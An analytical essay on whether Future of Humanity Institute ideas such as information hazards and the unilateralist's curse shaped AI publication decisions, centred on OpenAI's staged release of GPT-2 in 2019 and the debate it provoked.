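# The influence of Future of Humanity Institute ideas on AI release decisions and governance bodies

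## The institute, its three ideas and what would count as influence

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) was a research group at the University of Oxford that studied humanity's long-term prospects from 2005 to April 2024, including the risk of human extinction and the consequences of advanced artificial intelligence. Three ideas associated with it, the information hazard, the unilateralist's curse and differential technological development, concern knowledge or technology that could do harm once released. From 2019 onwards, several AI companies withheld models or released them in steps, a non-profit body wrote recommendations on publishing AI research, and extreme risks became a subject of British policy. People who had worked at FHI or read its papers had connections to several of these events. It is harder to say how far the ideas caused them, because organisations have many reasons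 for withholding their work, and it is easy to link a decision to a good theory afterwards.

### The institute

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded FHI in 2005 as a three-year project funded by the entrepreneur James Martin. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, the institute's final report, written by staff member Sandberg (2024), is the fullest account of what followed. In its early years FHI had three salaried researchers besides its director and worked mostly on the ethics of human enhancement. It turned towards AI around 2011, and Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* became a bestseller in 2014. Larger grants followed, especially from the foundation Open Philanthropy, which gave £1.6m in 2017 and £13.3m in 2018. Just before the pandemic the institute had about 40 staff.

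The political scientist Allan Dafoe set up the Governance of AI Program at FHI in 2017, and it became the institute's largest team. In 2021 the team left the university and became the independent Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy had frozen FHI's fundraising and hiring in 2020. In late 2023 it announced that it would not renew the remaining contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024.

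Former staff disagree about why FHI closed. Sandberg blames a "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy", though he concedes that FHI neglected university politics. The forum user Pablo (2024), in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, posted the report on the Effective Altruism Forum, the discussion board of a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good. In the replies, Carrick Flynn, who had needed 308 emails to get one small grant into FHI's account, wrote that Oxford had killed the institute. Another former member of staff, who had dealt with the faculty for four years, thought Bostrom's poor management of the relationship was probably the largest single contributor. The disagreement matters here mainly as a reason for caution about the sources, since much of the written history of FHI dates from the week of its closure and comes from people who were mourning it.

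### The three ideas

An information hazard is a risk of harm that arises from spreading true information. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, gives the example of a burglar who is helped by knowing where a family keeps its money and when it will be back. The paper catalogues several types of hazard. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general notion that a competent person could work out unaided. An attention hazard arises when someone points to a dangerous possibility that is already public, which saves an adversary the trouble of searching for it. Bostrom puts the policy implications outside the paper's scope.

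The unilateralist's curse concerns groups in which any one member can take a step that affects everybody. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, illustrate it with a sports team planning a surprise birthday party for its coach. Most of the players want to keep the secret, but one thinks it would be more fun to tell and lets it slip, spoiling the surprise. If every player judges independently and acts on that judgement, the outcome depends on the player most in favour of telling, and a larger team is more likely to include someone who favours it enough to do it. This can happen even though all the players may want the best for the coach. The paper proposes a principle of conformity, under which an actor in such a position should give weight to the group's judgement and not act on a private estimate alone.

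Differential technological development means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding protective ones, so that the protection arrives first. A household follows the same rule when it fits a smoke alarm before installing a wood stove. *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of low-emission energy, which can reduce the damage from climate change if it is advanced early. The rule goes beyond a general wish for safety by considering the order in which technologies arrive. Bostrom applied it to nanotechnology and superintelligence, both of which worried him. In a passage from his original paper, reproduced in the forum article *Differential technological development*, he wrote that getting nanotechnology first "would do little to diminish the risks of superintelligence". The same passage favours pursuing information technology and surveillance vigorously,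 because they can make people collectively smarter and regulation easier to enforce, so the idea is not a general argument for going slowly.

Three further terms describe practices that these ideas might have affected. Staged release means publishing an AI model in steps, for example from smaller to larger versions, with time between the steps to study misuse. OpenAI did this in 2019 with its text generator GPT-2. Publication norms are a research field's shared expectations about what its members publish, in what form and after what review. A developer releases a model with open weights when it publishes the trained parameters, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, so that anyone can run and alter it. The developer can't withdraw access later, as it could if it had kept the parameters on its own machines.

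### What FHI said about its own legacy

Sandberg's report lists all three ideas among the concepts "originally invented at FHI" that have become "almost commonplace" in discourse about humanity's future and in "macrostrategic analyses". Macrostrategy is FHI's own name for the study of how present actions connect to very long-term outcomes. It is believable that these terms are commonplace among people who do macrostrategy, but that is little evidence that the ideas affect a company's decision about whether to publish a model.

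"Invented at FHI" is also imprecise. The report's own footnote traces differential technological development to *Existential Risks* (2002), which Bostrom published while in Yale's philosophy department, three years before the institute existed. That paper may have introduced only the name, since Nielsen (2024) credits it with the term, "though of course not the concept". The other two ideas have a better claim to have originated at FHI because both first appeared in papers written there.

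Sandberg calls his report an oral history that will be neither unbiased nor complete. He adds that on many topics FHI was not the only early actor, and that associates elsewhere often did most of the work of building the field. He also has a personal stake, because he co-wrote the paper on the unilateralist's curse. These limits are ordinary in a memoir. The report is still good evidence for dates, staff and grants, but rather poor evidence for how much FHI changed the outside world.

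Other testimony adds less than it seems to. In the discussion under Pablo's post, one admirer called FHI "staggeringly influential" and credited it in significant part for insights including information hazards and the unilateralist's curse. Another reader reported using such concepts every week. Both were writing on a forum where FHI's vocabulary was already current. The Decoder's news article on the closure, *Nick Bostrom sparked a global AI debate*, traces many widespread concepts to the institute, but it relies largely on Sandberg's report and so cannot independently confirm it. A more sober estimate comes from inside FHI, in *Differential technology development*, where Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues presented a manuscript that had been "in the works at FHI for a while" and described the concept as fairly widely discussed, "but within a limited community". Sandberg was one of the five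 authors.

### Four tests

The claim that an idea influenced a decision is causal, so a resemblance between the two is not enough to support it. Four tests make the claim more exact.

Priority: the idea was available before the decision.

Channel: a document, a meeting, an adviser or an employee demonstrably brought the idea to the people who decided.

Distinctive content: the decision has some feature that this idea recommends and that ordinary caution does not.

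Counterfactual: without the idea, other sources would not have produced the same decision.

Priority is the easiest criterion to establish, but it rules out very little, because all three ideas predate every AI model staged or withheld from 2019 onwards. Differential technological development dates from 2002. The typology in *Information Hazards* existed in draft two years before publication (Bostrom, 2009), and *The Unilateralist’s Curse* appeared as a working paper three years before the journal version (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013). But a decision made after an idea was published may follow a practice that is older than the idea. American microbiologists agreed in 1974 to suspend research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety, which they did at the Asilomar conference the next year. The 2016 paper on the curse cites this episode, which took place nearly forty years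 before the curse was named, as an example of the remedy it proposes.

The channel test requires particulars. Sandberg writes that FHI researchers helped other organisations to consider their policies on information hazards. Such contact could matter, but he names no organisation and gives no date or source. If one of them was an AI laboratory, and the advice came before a decision to withhold a model, his sentence would be among the most important in the report. Without those details, it is a lead to follow up. Even a well-documented contact shows only that an idea could have travelled. Someone can spend two years at FHI and leave with a different idea, or may have gone there because of worries about AI that were already settled. In the second case, those worries led to both the job and the later caution, so it would be a mistake to credit FHI with the caution.

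Most claims of influence are hard to support because it is unclear whether the decision reflects anything distinctive in the institute's ideas. A company could commit to safety in general, or withhold a model because criminals might use it, without drawing on the institute's work. Behaviour specific to one of the three ideas would be better evidence. A developer acting on the idea of attention hazards would worry that a loud warning in its own announcement might advertise the danger. One acting on the unilateralist's curse would hold off on a release that it believed would do more good than harm, because others who could release something similar had judged otherwise. One acting on differential development would delay a technology until a particular defence against it was ready, or fund the defence first.

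The counterfactual test never gives a clean result, because nobody can rerun 2019 without FHI. The alternative is to compare an organisation's decision with those of similar organisations that had no contact with FHI, with its own earlier decisions, and with older disclosure rules in computer security and the life sciences. The test can also be too strict. If two traditions each gave a laboratory sufficient reason to delay a release, removing either one would leave the delay in place, so under a strict reading neither would count as an influence. It seems fairer to say that a rival source reduces FHI's credit without eliminating it, and to look for smaller effects too. An idea may change a decision's date, its form or the words the company uses to explain it, even if the decision itself stays the same.

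### Three outcomes, and the trouble with citations

These tests can distinguish three things that are often all called "influence". First, an idea may have shaped a decision, meaning that the people who made it reasoned with the idea and would have acted differently without it. Second, people may have carried an idea into an organisation without naming it. Habits of thought picked up in seminars, for example, can shape someone's sense of what a responsible release looks like, even though no document mentions where those habits came from. Third, the idea may be a later rationalisation, in which a company decides for other reasons, such as cost, publicity, fear of blame or a rival's plans, and then uses the idea to explain its decision.

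Rationalisation need not be dishonest. People often look for the best argument for what they have already done and sincerely come to remember it as their reason. A company that has justified one delay by citing a principle will find critics and employees quoting that principle at the next release, and it may then influence the decision, even if it had no influence on the first. The verdict on influence can therefore differ between decisions by the same organisation.

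A citation does not prove influence, and a missing one is only weak evidence against it, partly because company announcements and government strategies cite very little and partly because ideas can lose their original names. The clearest example comes from FHI's own circle, where a five-author manuscript on "differential technology development" appeared in a journal in 2024 under the name "risk-sensitive innovation". A search for Bostrom's phrase could miss this paper, though its writers had worked on his concept for years. Bostrom and colleagues also note that sharing the relevant information may itself be the step in dispute, so an organisation that took this seriously might have reason not to publish its reasoning. A missing citation is stronger evidence against influence when a document has a long reference list and credits other traditions for the very point that FHI would have supplied.

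A citation is weak evidence of influence. Authors cite works out of courtesy, at a reviewer's request, to support a conclusion they had already reached, or because one of many co-authors happens to know the literature. The 2016 paper on the curse, for example, refers to the screening procedures that a group of scientific journals adopted for papers open to misuse, but only as an example of a convention that may have helped to lift the curse. That reference doesn't show that the journals inspired the theory, whose close relative, according to the paper, is the winner's curse, a result about overbidding in auctions. A citation is stronger evidence when it appears in a document written before the decision, in the passage where the writers give their reasons, and supports a point they could not easily have found elsewhere.

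## What the ideas recommend about publishing AI research

A decision can show an idea's influence only if the idea recommends a particular action. None of the three founding papers is about releasing AI models, so readers have to infer advice for laboratories from arguments about pathogens, bombs and auctions. Bostrom's later paper on openness in AI comes closer to the question but makes almost no explicit use of the three ideas.

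### Information hazards

Bostrom's hazard categories apply differently to the parts of an AI release. Trained weights and working code pose a data hazard because anyone who obtains them can use them at once. A paper describing the method poses an idea hazard because a competent team can fill in the details. Even a bare demonstration poses an idea hazard, since proof that something is possible makes it more likely that someone else will manage it. The announcement may add an attention hazard. A laboratory that keeps its weights secret while telling the press how dangerous they are reduces the data hazard but may increase the attention hazard. Bostrom warns that clumsy attempts at suppression often backfire. For example, Margaret Thatcher's attempt to ban *Spycatcher* in the 1980s made a bestseller of a book he calls rather dull.

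Other categories are broader. A development hazard arises when progress in a field gives people new capabilities whose bad consequences don't depend on an existing rivalry. Publishing a more efficient training method could be hazardous even if criminals have no use for it today. A competitiveness hazard is the risk that a competitor becomes stronger by learning something, and Bostrom treats the loss of a firm's intellectual property as a special case. A company that hides its training methods from rivals is therefore managing an information hazard in his sense, whether or not this makes the public safer, so readers could infer little about its motive from its use of the term.

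Bostrom's "Information Hazards" gives no rule for deciding what to publish. It leaves open how common or serious the harms are, and how they compare with the benefits of information. Bostrom writes that in many cases the best response is to carry on as though the hazard did not exist. When a response is needed, researchers can invest less in making certain discoveries, choose a safer format or, if the danger lies in partial information, publish more. He is wary of secrecy, which has often served special interests.

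*Information Hazards* closes with two opposed attitudes and doesn't choose between them. One is to steer research away from dangerous areas, and to involve outsiders in doing so because scholars favour their own fields. The other is to defend free inquiry almost without limit, partly because each convenient exception could weaken fragile norms of truth-seeking. A laboratory could therefore cite the paper accurately whether it published all of its research or none of it.

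### The curse in numbers

Bostrom and colleagues give the unilateralist's curse a simple mathematical form. Suppose that several laboratories have trained similar models and that any of them can release one. Release has the same true value V for the world whoever does it, but no laboratory knows V. Each forms an estimate equal to V plus a random error, independent of the others' errors, and releases if the estimate is above zero. If V is negative, a single laboratory releases by mistake with probability p = 1 − F(−V), where F(x) is the probability that an error is no larger than x. With N laboratories, the probability that at least one releases is

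1 − (1 − p)^N = 1 − F(−V)^N.

If release is truly worth −1 and the errors are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, a laboratory releases only if its error exceeds 1, which happens with probability 0.16. The probability that all five laboratories hold back is 0.84^5, or 0.42, so the probability that at least one releases is 0.58. The same calculation for a release worth +1 gives the last column of the table.

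| Laboratories able to release | Chance of release if it is worth −1 | Chance of release if it is worth +1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 0.29 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 0.58 | over 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.82 | over 0.99 |

One bold laboratory is enough for a release to happen, so the caution of the others prevents neither good releases nor bad ones. Very harmful releases are less likely, because a laboratory has to make a larger error to judge them worthwhile. A release worth −2 happens with probability 0.11 if five laboratories can make it, and 0.21 if ten can. The curse matters most for moderately harmful releases, about which sensible people could disagree.

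*Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) describes the related winner's curse, in which the highest bidder at an auction may have paid too much, judging by what everyone else thought the item was worth. Bostrom and colleagues give an example from publishing. Until the late 1970s, only four governments are thought to have known how a hydrogen bomb works, and each had kept the secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, believed that nuclear secrecy did more harm than disclosure, so they pieced the mechanism together and printed it. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to call this a mistake. They are more confident that Thomas Austin made one when he imported a dozen or two rabbits to Australia for hunting in 1859.

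Two assumptions limit what the calculation implies for a company. The first is that the actors care only about the common good. A company that releases a harmful model because it expects to profit has made a different kind of mistake, and consulting equally commercial rivals may not correct it. The second is that other actors could take the same action. A laboratory whose system nobody else can build does not face the unilateralist's curse, even if the system is dangerous, and has to rely on its own estimate.

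### The principle of conformity

The proposed remedy is for people who could take or block a step alone, and who want to act for the common good, to become less willing to act alone. Their willingness should fall just enough that, if everyone did the same, the curse would no longer lead to too many steps or too few.

Laboratories could begin by pooling their evidence and reasoning. But they may not know who else has a similar model, and describing their own may disclose the information they are unsure about releasing. People can also still disagree after hearing all the same facts.

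A laboratory can instead correct its own estimate without talking to anyone. It works out what release is probably worth on the assumption that it is the most optimistic of those who could release, because its decision changes the outcome only in that case. In practice, it sets a higher bar for release. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the best bar for a case in which the true value is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. With two laboratories, each should release only if its estimate exceeds 0.54, and with four, only if it exceeds 1. If four laboratories adopt a bar of 1, the chance that one of them makes a release worth −1 falls from 0.50 to 0.09, while a release worth +1 still goes ahead with probability 0.94. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people can often apply this method, because human reasoning only approximates the ideal and people can seldom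 put a number on the value of a real decision.

The last approach lets everyone disagree but not act on the disagreement, which Bostrom and colleagues summarize as "comply in action, defy in thought". A majority vote among five laboratories would approve the release worth −1 with probability 0.03, compared with 0.58 when each acts alone. Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest person decide, would reduce the probability to 0.16, because only one person's judgment would count. If the laboratories can't communicate, each can imagine how a vote would go and abide by the result.

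They can also defer to existing laws and conventions, which many people already accept. National law works less well for anything that crosses borders. If every laboratory obeys its own government, the country with the most favorable view of release is likely to allow it, and the unilateralist's curse recurs among governments.

### Objections to conformity

Real laboratories make correlated errors, because their researchers read many of the same papers and may share a general optimism about technology. This weakens the unilateralist's curse. If half the variance of each error is common to all five laboratories, the chance that at least one releases work worth −1 falls from 0.58 to about 0.41. If they all make exactly the same error, it is 0.16, as for a single laboratory. But shared error also makes voting a weaker remedy, because people with the same bias will vote for the same mistake.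 In a note to their 2013 working paper, Bostrom and colleagues accept that actors' information will usually overlap, and they claim that voting reduces bias only where individual biases are at least partly independent. A laboratory should therefore consult people unlike its own staff, so a close rival may be a poor choice.

The curse also applies when any one actor can block a step. If a release worth +1 needs the consent of five laboratories, the same arithmetic gives a probability of 0.58 that at least one refuses. Permanent members of the United Nations Security Council have this power over most resolutions, and some of their vetoes may reflect honest errors about the common good. Bostrom and colleagues therefore apply the principle to blocking as well as acting, so the theory is not a general case for caution, though it is easy to read it as one. An industry agreement that let the most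 worried company stop everyone else's releases would replace the risk of mistaken unilateral releases with the risk of mistaken unilateral vetoes.

Bostrom and colleagues discuss one objection, about dissent, at more length than any other. Much of what people now regard as progress began with mavericks whose contemporaries disapproved of them. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret record of the Vietnam War, although most officials with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. If he had imagined a vote among those officials and followed it, he would have kept quiet. Bostrom and colleagues admit that it is "not at all clear" that general conformity would have improved history. A critical essay, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, quotes this admission against them.

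They reply that people may remember the successes of lone actors better than the failures, that Ellsberg could have imagined a wider vote that included the public, and that past societies may have discouraged independent action so strongly that the curse was a useful counterweight. They accept that, if this last reply is right, removing the curse could make things worse wherever a strong pressure to conform remains. They suspect that modern science has little such pressure, because scientists win honours for originality and for being first. That seems true of AI research too, although an employee thinking of exposing a company's unsafe release may be closer to Ellsberg's position.

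Bostrom and colleagues' working paper raises a further objection to conformity, which they left out of the published version. Conformity helps groups that are already powerful to coordinate, and society may prefer some groups to coordinate badly. Their example is a cartel of mafia bosses, any of whom could destroy it by leaving. A milder form of the same worry would arise if a few large AI companies agreed on what everyone else may see. Consulting more widely could address this worry, but outsiders can't judge whether to disclose a secret without learning it. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the insiders imagine how outsiders would vote if they knew the secret. This leaves the decision with the insiders, who have to represent the outsiders fairly.

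### Which technology comes first

A laboratory following differential technological development would publish protective work quickly and dangerous work slowly, because publication usually speeds up the field it concerns. In the 2002 paper, Bostrom also proposed a public watchdog that could commission advance reviews of hazardous experiments, since existing reviews often relied on researchers who wanted the experiments to go ahead. He was thinking of accidents in physics, but a company that assesses its own model before release has the same conflict of interest.

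The rule assumes that someone can tell protective work from dangerous work, and Bostrom's later writing shows how hard this is. *Information Hazards* notes that bioweapons engineers would draw on medicine and genetics, and that AI researchers may benefit from neuroscience and semiconductor physics. *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* adds that basic AI research is rarely specific to one application, because its appeal is that the same algorithms work on many tasks. A laboratory can withhold code for an autonomous weapon, but if it publishes a general learning method, it makes the harmful uses available along with the harmless ones.

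Even when the categories are clear, the effect of publishing may be unclear. Bostrom gives arguments in both directions and does not decide which is stronger. Greater openness in AI research could favour capabilities over safety, because safety researchers would share most of their work anyway and so have less to gain from a change of policy. It could also favour safety, because outsiders may notice dangers that a project's own staff would prefer not to see.

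The rule is more useful where a particular tool protects against a particular misuse. Sandbrink and colleagues examined this kind of interaction in their 2022 extension of the idea. Later writers on the offence–defence balance of knowledge similarly ask whether each publication helps attackers more than defenders.

Slowing down can also make sense for the leader in a technology race. *Information Hazards* describes a country that has a large lead in military technology but whose discoveries leak to its enemies. Advancing faster may only give both sides more destructive weapons sooner, so the country might do better to advance as slowly as it can while keeping an acceptable lead. By the same reasoning, a leading AI laboratory whose methods leak could have grounds for delaying its research as well as publication.

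### Bostrom on openness in AI

Bostrom (2016) first issued the openness paper as an FHI technical report, and the journal *Global Policy* published it in 2017. By openness he means releasing source code promptly and publishing freely about algorithms and scientific insights. He expects mostly good effects in the short term, because more people can use existing techniques at little cost. The medium-term effects are less certain, since firms may invest less in research if they can't keep the results to themselves. He still thinks that a single laboratory being more open about basic research would probably speed up progress, and that faster progress would probably be beneficial over that period. Openness also helps a laboratory hire, because talented researchers like to work where they can publish and build a reputation.

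Bostrom's long-term analysis is less favourable to openness, mainly because sharing code and science narrows the gap between competitors. He imagines a safety mechanism that takes six months to build after the rest of an advanced AI system is ready. A developer with a comfortable lead can wait for it, but one in a close race would lose the lead to someone less careful by waiting. The same problem arises if the safe version of a system runs a hundred times slower than the unsafe one. If enough competitors are close behind, he expects at least one to be willing to proceed without adequate safeguards.

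That is very nearly the unilateralist's curse, which Bostrom never names in the text, although he lists the paper on it among his references. He doesn't cite *Information Hazards*. FHI's own director wrote at length about openness in AI without using either term, so their absence from a company's announcement is weak evidence that the company was unaware of them. His argument also shows that a laboratory could choose secrecy for competitive reasons alone.

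But openness also makes it less likely that a small group will monopolise advanced AI, and Bostrom quotes Elon Musk giving this as a reason for founding OpenAI. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, reported that people who worked on AI safety disagreed about openness, and that many feared concentrating control of advanced AI in a few hands. Bostrom thinks the case for openness depends partly on whose interests count. Someone who gives priority to people now alive has more reason to want openness, because they might live to benefit from faster progress. The risk of extinction matters more if future generations are given equal weight, and on that view he judges the closer race to be harmful on balance.

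Bostrom's practical advice depends on what a laboratory might disclose. He considers sharing safety techniques "unambiguously good", as long as it doesn't reveal too much else. He generally welcomes openness about a project's values, goals and governance, because rivals who expect to share in its success have less reason to race against it. Openness about capabilities helps society prepare but might intensify the race. For code and science, the best policy may change over time. If advanced AI is far off, whatever a laboratory publishes now will have spread by the decisive stage anyway, so it could publish openly at first and stop later. Bostrom recognises a drawback to this plan, which is that a laboratory that may stop publishing at any time can't use its openness as a credible promise to share the benefits.

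In a footnote, Bostrom says that an exceptionally altruistic and careful group might have reason to keep outsiders away, because they could dilute its concern for the public good. He adds that most groups will probably think of themselves as exceptionally altruistic, whether they are or not, so the argument could easily support rationalisations. He also thanks Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, the founders of the AI company DeepMind, for comments and discussion. He could therefore convey his thinking about openness to the head of at least one laboratory, though the acknowledgement doesn't show what any of the three did with it.

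### The conduct each idea predicts

The most distinctive predictions follow from the unilateralist's curse. A laboratory influenced by this idea would find out who else could release a similar model and what they had decided. Before release, it would consult them or at least try to imagine how they would vote, and it might hold back even if its own estimate favoured going ahead. It would be more cautious the more others were able to act. Competitive reasoning usually leads to the opposite conclusion, since a company can argue that if many others are able to release a model, one of them will do so anyway. The laboratory would also not block a release that most informed people supported. A company that withholds a model because it believes release would do more harm than good is acting on its own judgement and does not need the theory to reach that decision.

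The idea of information hazards predicts how a laboratory would decide what to release more than what it would decide. The laboratory would assess the weights, code, written method and publicity separately, and might publish some while withholding others. A quiet announcement would be better evidence of influence than a secret model, because companies have commercial reasons to keep models secret but seldom to avoid attention. Internal documents that use Bostrom's categories would be better evidence still, if they predate the decision.

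Differential technological development implies that a company delaying a model should name the defence it is waiting for. A fixed six-month pause in which nobody builds anything would fit this principle badly, even if it proved useful for other reasons.

A company acting on Bostrom's openness paper would restrict code and technical insights as AI becomes more powerful, but continue to share its safety methods, goals and plans. A company protecting its commercial interests would also impose those restrictions, so what it continues to share is better evidence of the paper's influence. If it stops sharing its code and its safety research at the same time, protecting an advantage over competitors explains the change at least as well as Bostrom's argument does.

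## The documentary record of GPT-2's staged release

OpenAI released its text generator GPT-2 in four steps between February and November 2019 and published its reasons as it went, so readers can compare them with what each of FHI's ideas recommends. Several outside groups built their own versions that year, and two publicly explained why they did or did not release theirs. This makes the episode a rough test of the unilateralist's curse.

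### Four models in nine months

GPT-2 is a language model, a program that OpenAI trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from the internet. Given an opening, it could continue coherently for a page or more. OpenAI reported in its announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), that GPT-2 wrote reasonable text about half the time on subjects common in its training data, such as Brexit, and could do poorly on technical ones. The company feared that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others online or mass-produce spam, so it withheld the full model, the dataset and the training code, and published a much smaller model with a technical paper.

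In the February announcement, OpenAI promised to discuss its release strategy again in six months but gave no schedule for releasing larger versions. It introduced the term "staged release" in May, in an update to the same post.

| Month in 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI published with the model |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Code for generating text, and a technical paper |
| May | 355 million | A large set of outputs from all four sizes, and a first analysis of how to detect them |
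| August | 774 million | A legal agreement for sharing models, and a report on the release |
| November | 1.5 billion | Code and weights, partly to help researchers detect the model's output |

The May update and much of the early commentary give the two smaller model sizes as 117 million and 345 million parameters. OpenAI explained in a note accompanying its code that it had miscounted.

In May OpenAI also listed factors it had weighed before releasing the second model, including how easily people could generate coherent text with each model size, evidence of use so far, demand for beneficial uses, expert advice, and how soon others were likely to build and publish something similar. In August it planned to release the largest model within a few months, but warned that a partner's findings or misuse of the 774-million-parameter model could change this.

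Other developers had released larger language models by the time OpenAI released the final GPT-2 model in November. OpenAI explained in *GPT-2: 1.5B release* (2019) that it had still kept to its "original staged release plan" to give the field a complete test case. The last months of delay therefore seem to have been more about setting a precedent than keeping a dangerous capability out of circulation.

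### What the partners found

OpenAI gave four research institutions access to the full model before releasing it to the public, and described their work in its August follow-up. Cornell University studied how easily machine-written disinformation deceives people. A centre on terrorism and extremism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies explored how extremists might use the model. The University of Oregon developed tests for bias. The University of Texas at Austin studied whether detectors still work after someone fine-tunes the model (trains it further on a particular kind of text).

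The sharing agreement was non-commercial and included a 30-day safety review before publication. The review was a way of handling findings about the model as possible information hazards, but a software company that asks outside testers to hold their results for a month does much the same thing without drawing on philosophy.

Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain, OpenAI's research partners at Cornell, found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for genuine *New York Times* articles. A person had selected some of the samples, as a propagandist might, so the figure reflects human selection as well as the model's writing. OpenAI wrote that such results made it generally more cautious about releasing language models, but the same post announced the release of the 774-million-parameter version.

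Detecting machine-written text was harder than OpenAI had hoped. The company estimated that a useful detector would need to be 99.9% to 99.99% accurate, while existing methods reached the low to mid 90s and did worse on text from fine-tuned models. The standard is so high because people write most text. If a detector wrongly flagged 5% of human writing, it would lead to 50,000 false accusations for every million human-written texts.

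OpenAI reported minimal evidence of misuse in its final technical report. The delay may have given people time to prepare, or GPT-2 may never have been useful enough to criminals to need a delay. OpenAI also couldn't observe every use, and in May it had included "expert-informed inferences about unobservable uses" among the factors it considered.

### Reasons and references

OpenAI named none of FHI's three ideas in the February post, its May update or the August follow-up. The final technical report has 82 references, none to a work by Bostrom. The vocabulary comes from computer security. In February OpenAI called its decision an "experiment in responsible disclosure", and the report contains the phrase "security through obscurity", which means protecting a system by keeping outsiders from knowing how it works. The company also pointed to biotechnology and cybersecurity as fields with long-running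 debates about responsible publication. OpenAI could have cited Bostrom but credited other fields, which counts against direct influence.

FHI's ideas could have reached OpenAI indirectly through one working paper cited in the technical report. The paper, by Aviv Ovadya of the Thoughtful Technology Project and Jess Whittlestone of the University of Cambridge, discusses the malicious use of synthetic media. It appeared in the summer of 2019, so however much it drew on FHI's work, it could have affected how OpenAI explained its policy in November but not the decision in February.

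OpenAI's conduct may still fit the idea of information hazards, even if nobody named it. The company withheld the weights and published the method, treating the parts of its work separately as a laboratory thinking about such hazards would. Its handling of publicity fits much less well. The announcement listed malicious uses one by one, beside striking samples of the model's output. A company worried about attention hazards would probably have released the small model quietly.

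Parts of the record match the unilateralist's curse more closely. OpenAI knew in February that others could reproduce its results, and it hoped that withholding the model would limit "the initial set of organizations who may choose to do this". Reducing the number of actors who can release a model is one way to weaken the curse. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. It found these conversations difficult because they required talking candidly about proprietary systems and because it was unclear whom to approach in each organisation. Bostrom and colleagues had foreseen almost the same problem. OpenAI also wrote in its technical report that the impact of one publication decision depends on the decisions of others, which is the premise of the curse.

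Any business strategist would also accept this premise, so the conclusion OpenAI drew from it matters more. In May, OpenAI argued that systems like the 355-million model were already "well within the reach of many actors", and that this had informed its decision about what to release. It treated this as a reason to release, whereas a laboratory guided by the unilateralist's curse would have treated it as a reason for caution. OpenAI's reasoning may well be sensible, since withholding a model achieves little if everyone already has one like it. But nothing in these documents suggests that others' disagreement led OpenAI to hold back a model it thought safe to publish.

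Under differential technological development, OpenAI would have had to say which defence it was waiting for. It called for better countermeasures, released outputs so that researchers could build detectors, and paid attention to the results. It then published the full model while detection was still, by its own account, an unsolved problem, partly because it thought having the model would help people solve it. Releasing a dangerous tool in order to build the defence reverses the usual order. In the February post, OpenAI also said it thought it impossible to control work of this kind without slowing AI as a whole, because the techniques behind GPT-2 are central to AI research.

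Bostrom's paper on openness matches the GPT-2 release more closely than any of the three ideas. It recommends sharing safety work freely even where a laboratory has reason to restrict its code. OpenAI did roughly this, publishing its detection research, legal agreement and release policy while withholding the weights. It also quoted a line from its Charter of the previous year that anticipates this combination, so OpenAI at least did not invent the approach to excuse its handling of GPT-2, wherever the idea came from.

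The February post also shows that OpenAI consulted someone at FHI before publishing its reasoning. OpenAI thanked eleven people for feedback on drafts, including Allan Dafoe, who led FHI's programme on AI governance. The acknowledgement doesn't show whether he changed anything, or whether OpenAI had already made its decision and wanted help only with the explanation.

Published documents can't resolve this. They establish dates, wording, the terms of agreements and the arguments a company was willing to make publicly, but not what people said in meetings. In this case they probably leave out a lot, because an outsider who spoke to OpenAI's staff in June came away thinking there had been much more internal discussion than the announcement suggested. Shevlane's *Artefacts of Intelligence* draws on 42 interviews as well as published texts to study this and related cases.

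### Criticism and OpenAI's answer

The EFF, an American digital-rights organisation, objected that OpenAI was endangering a culture of open publication. It argued that private laboratories already have commercial reasons to withhold data and code, and that the expectation that everyone publishes is one of the few pressures on them to share. If a prominent laboratory broke with that expectation, others could decide that secrecy was acceptable, and AI research might come to resemble an arms race between large companies.

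This criticism complicates any explanation of the decision based on the unilateralist's curse. Bostrom and colleagues suggest deferring to existing conventions, and the convention in machine learning was to publish, so OpenAI would be the party that acted alone. Their theory allows a reply, since withholding the model did not prevent anyone else from publishing and, unlike a release, could be reversed. But someone applying only the principle of conformity could have advised OpenAI in 2019 to release the model.

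Jeremy Howard of fast.ai, a group that teaches machine learning, responded within a day in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019). He reported the accusation that OpenAI was courting the media, but he did not claim to know whether it should have released the model. He agreed that judging malicious use requires people from several disciplines and knowledge of history in related fields. He set out the case for release mainly because he thought it had received little careful attention.

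*OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, published in The Gradient, compared GPT-2 with Photoshop. It argued that edited photographs would have been very effective propaganda a century ago, when people took a photograph as proof, but that the public has since learned to doubt them and would learn to doubt text as well. A reply in the same magazine, *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, defended the company on the grounds that fake media had never been so easy to generate and people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth. The two articles, neither of which relies on FHI's ideas, disagree about how quickly people adapt, and a staged release gives people time to do so.

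The most widespread accusation was that OpenAI was seeking publicity. *The Hacker Learns to Trust*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, described this as the main response in the news and on Twitter. OpenAI gave its critics some support by admitting in a footnote that it had chosen its samples by hand and was "engaging in some meta-cherry-picking", though it believed the samples were fairly representative.

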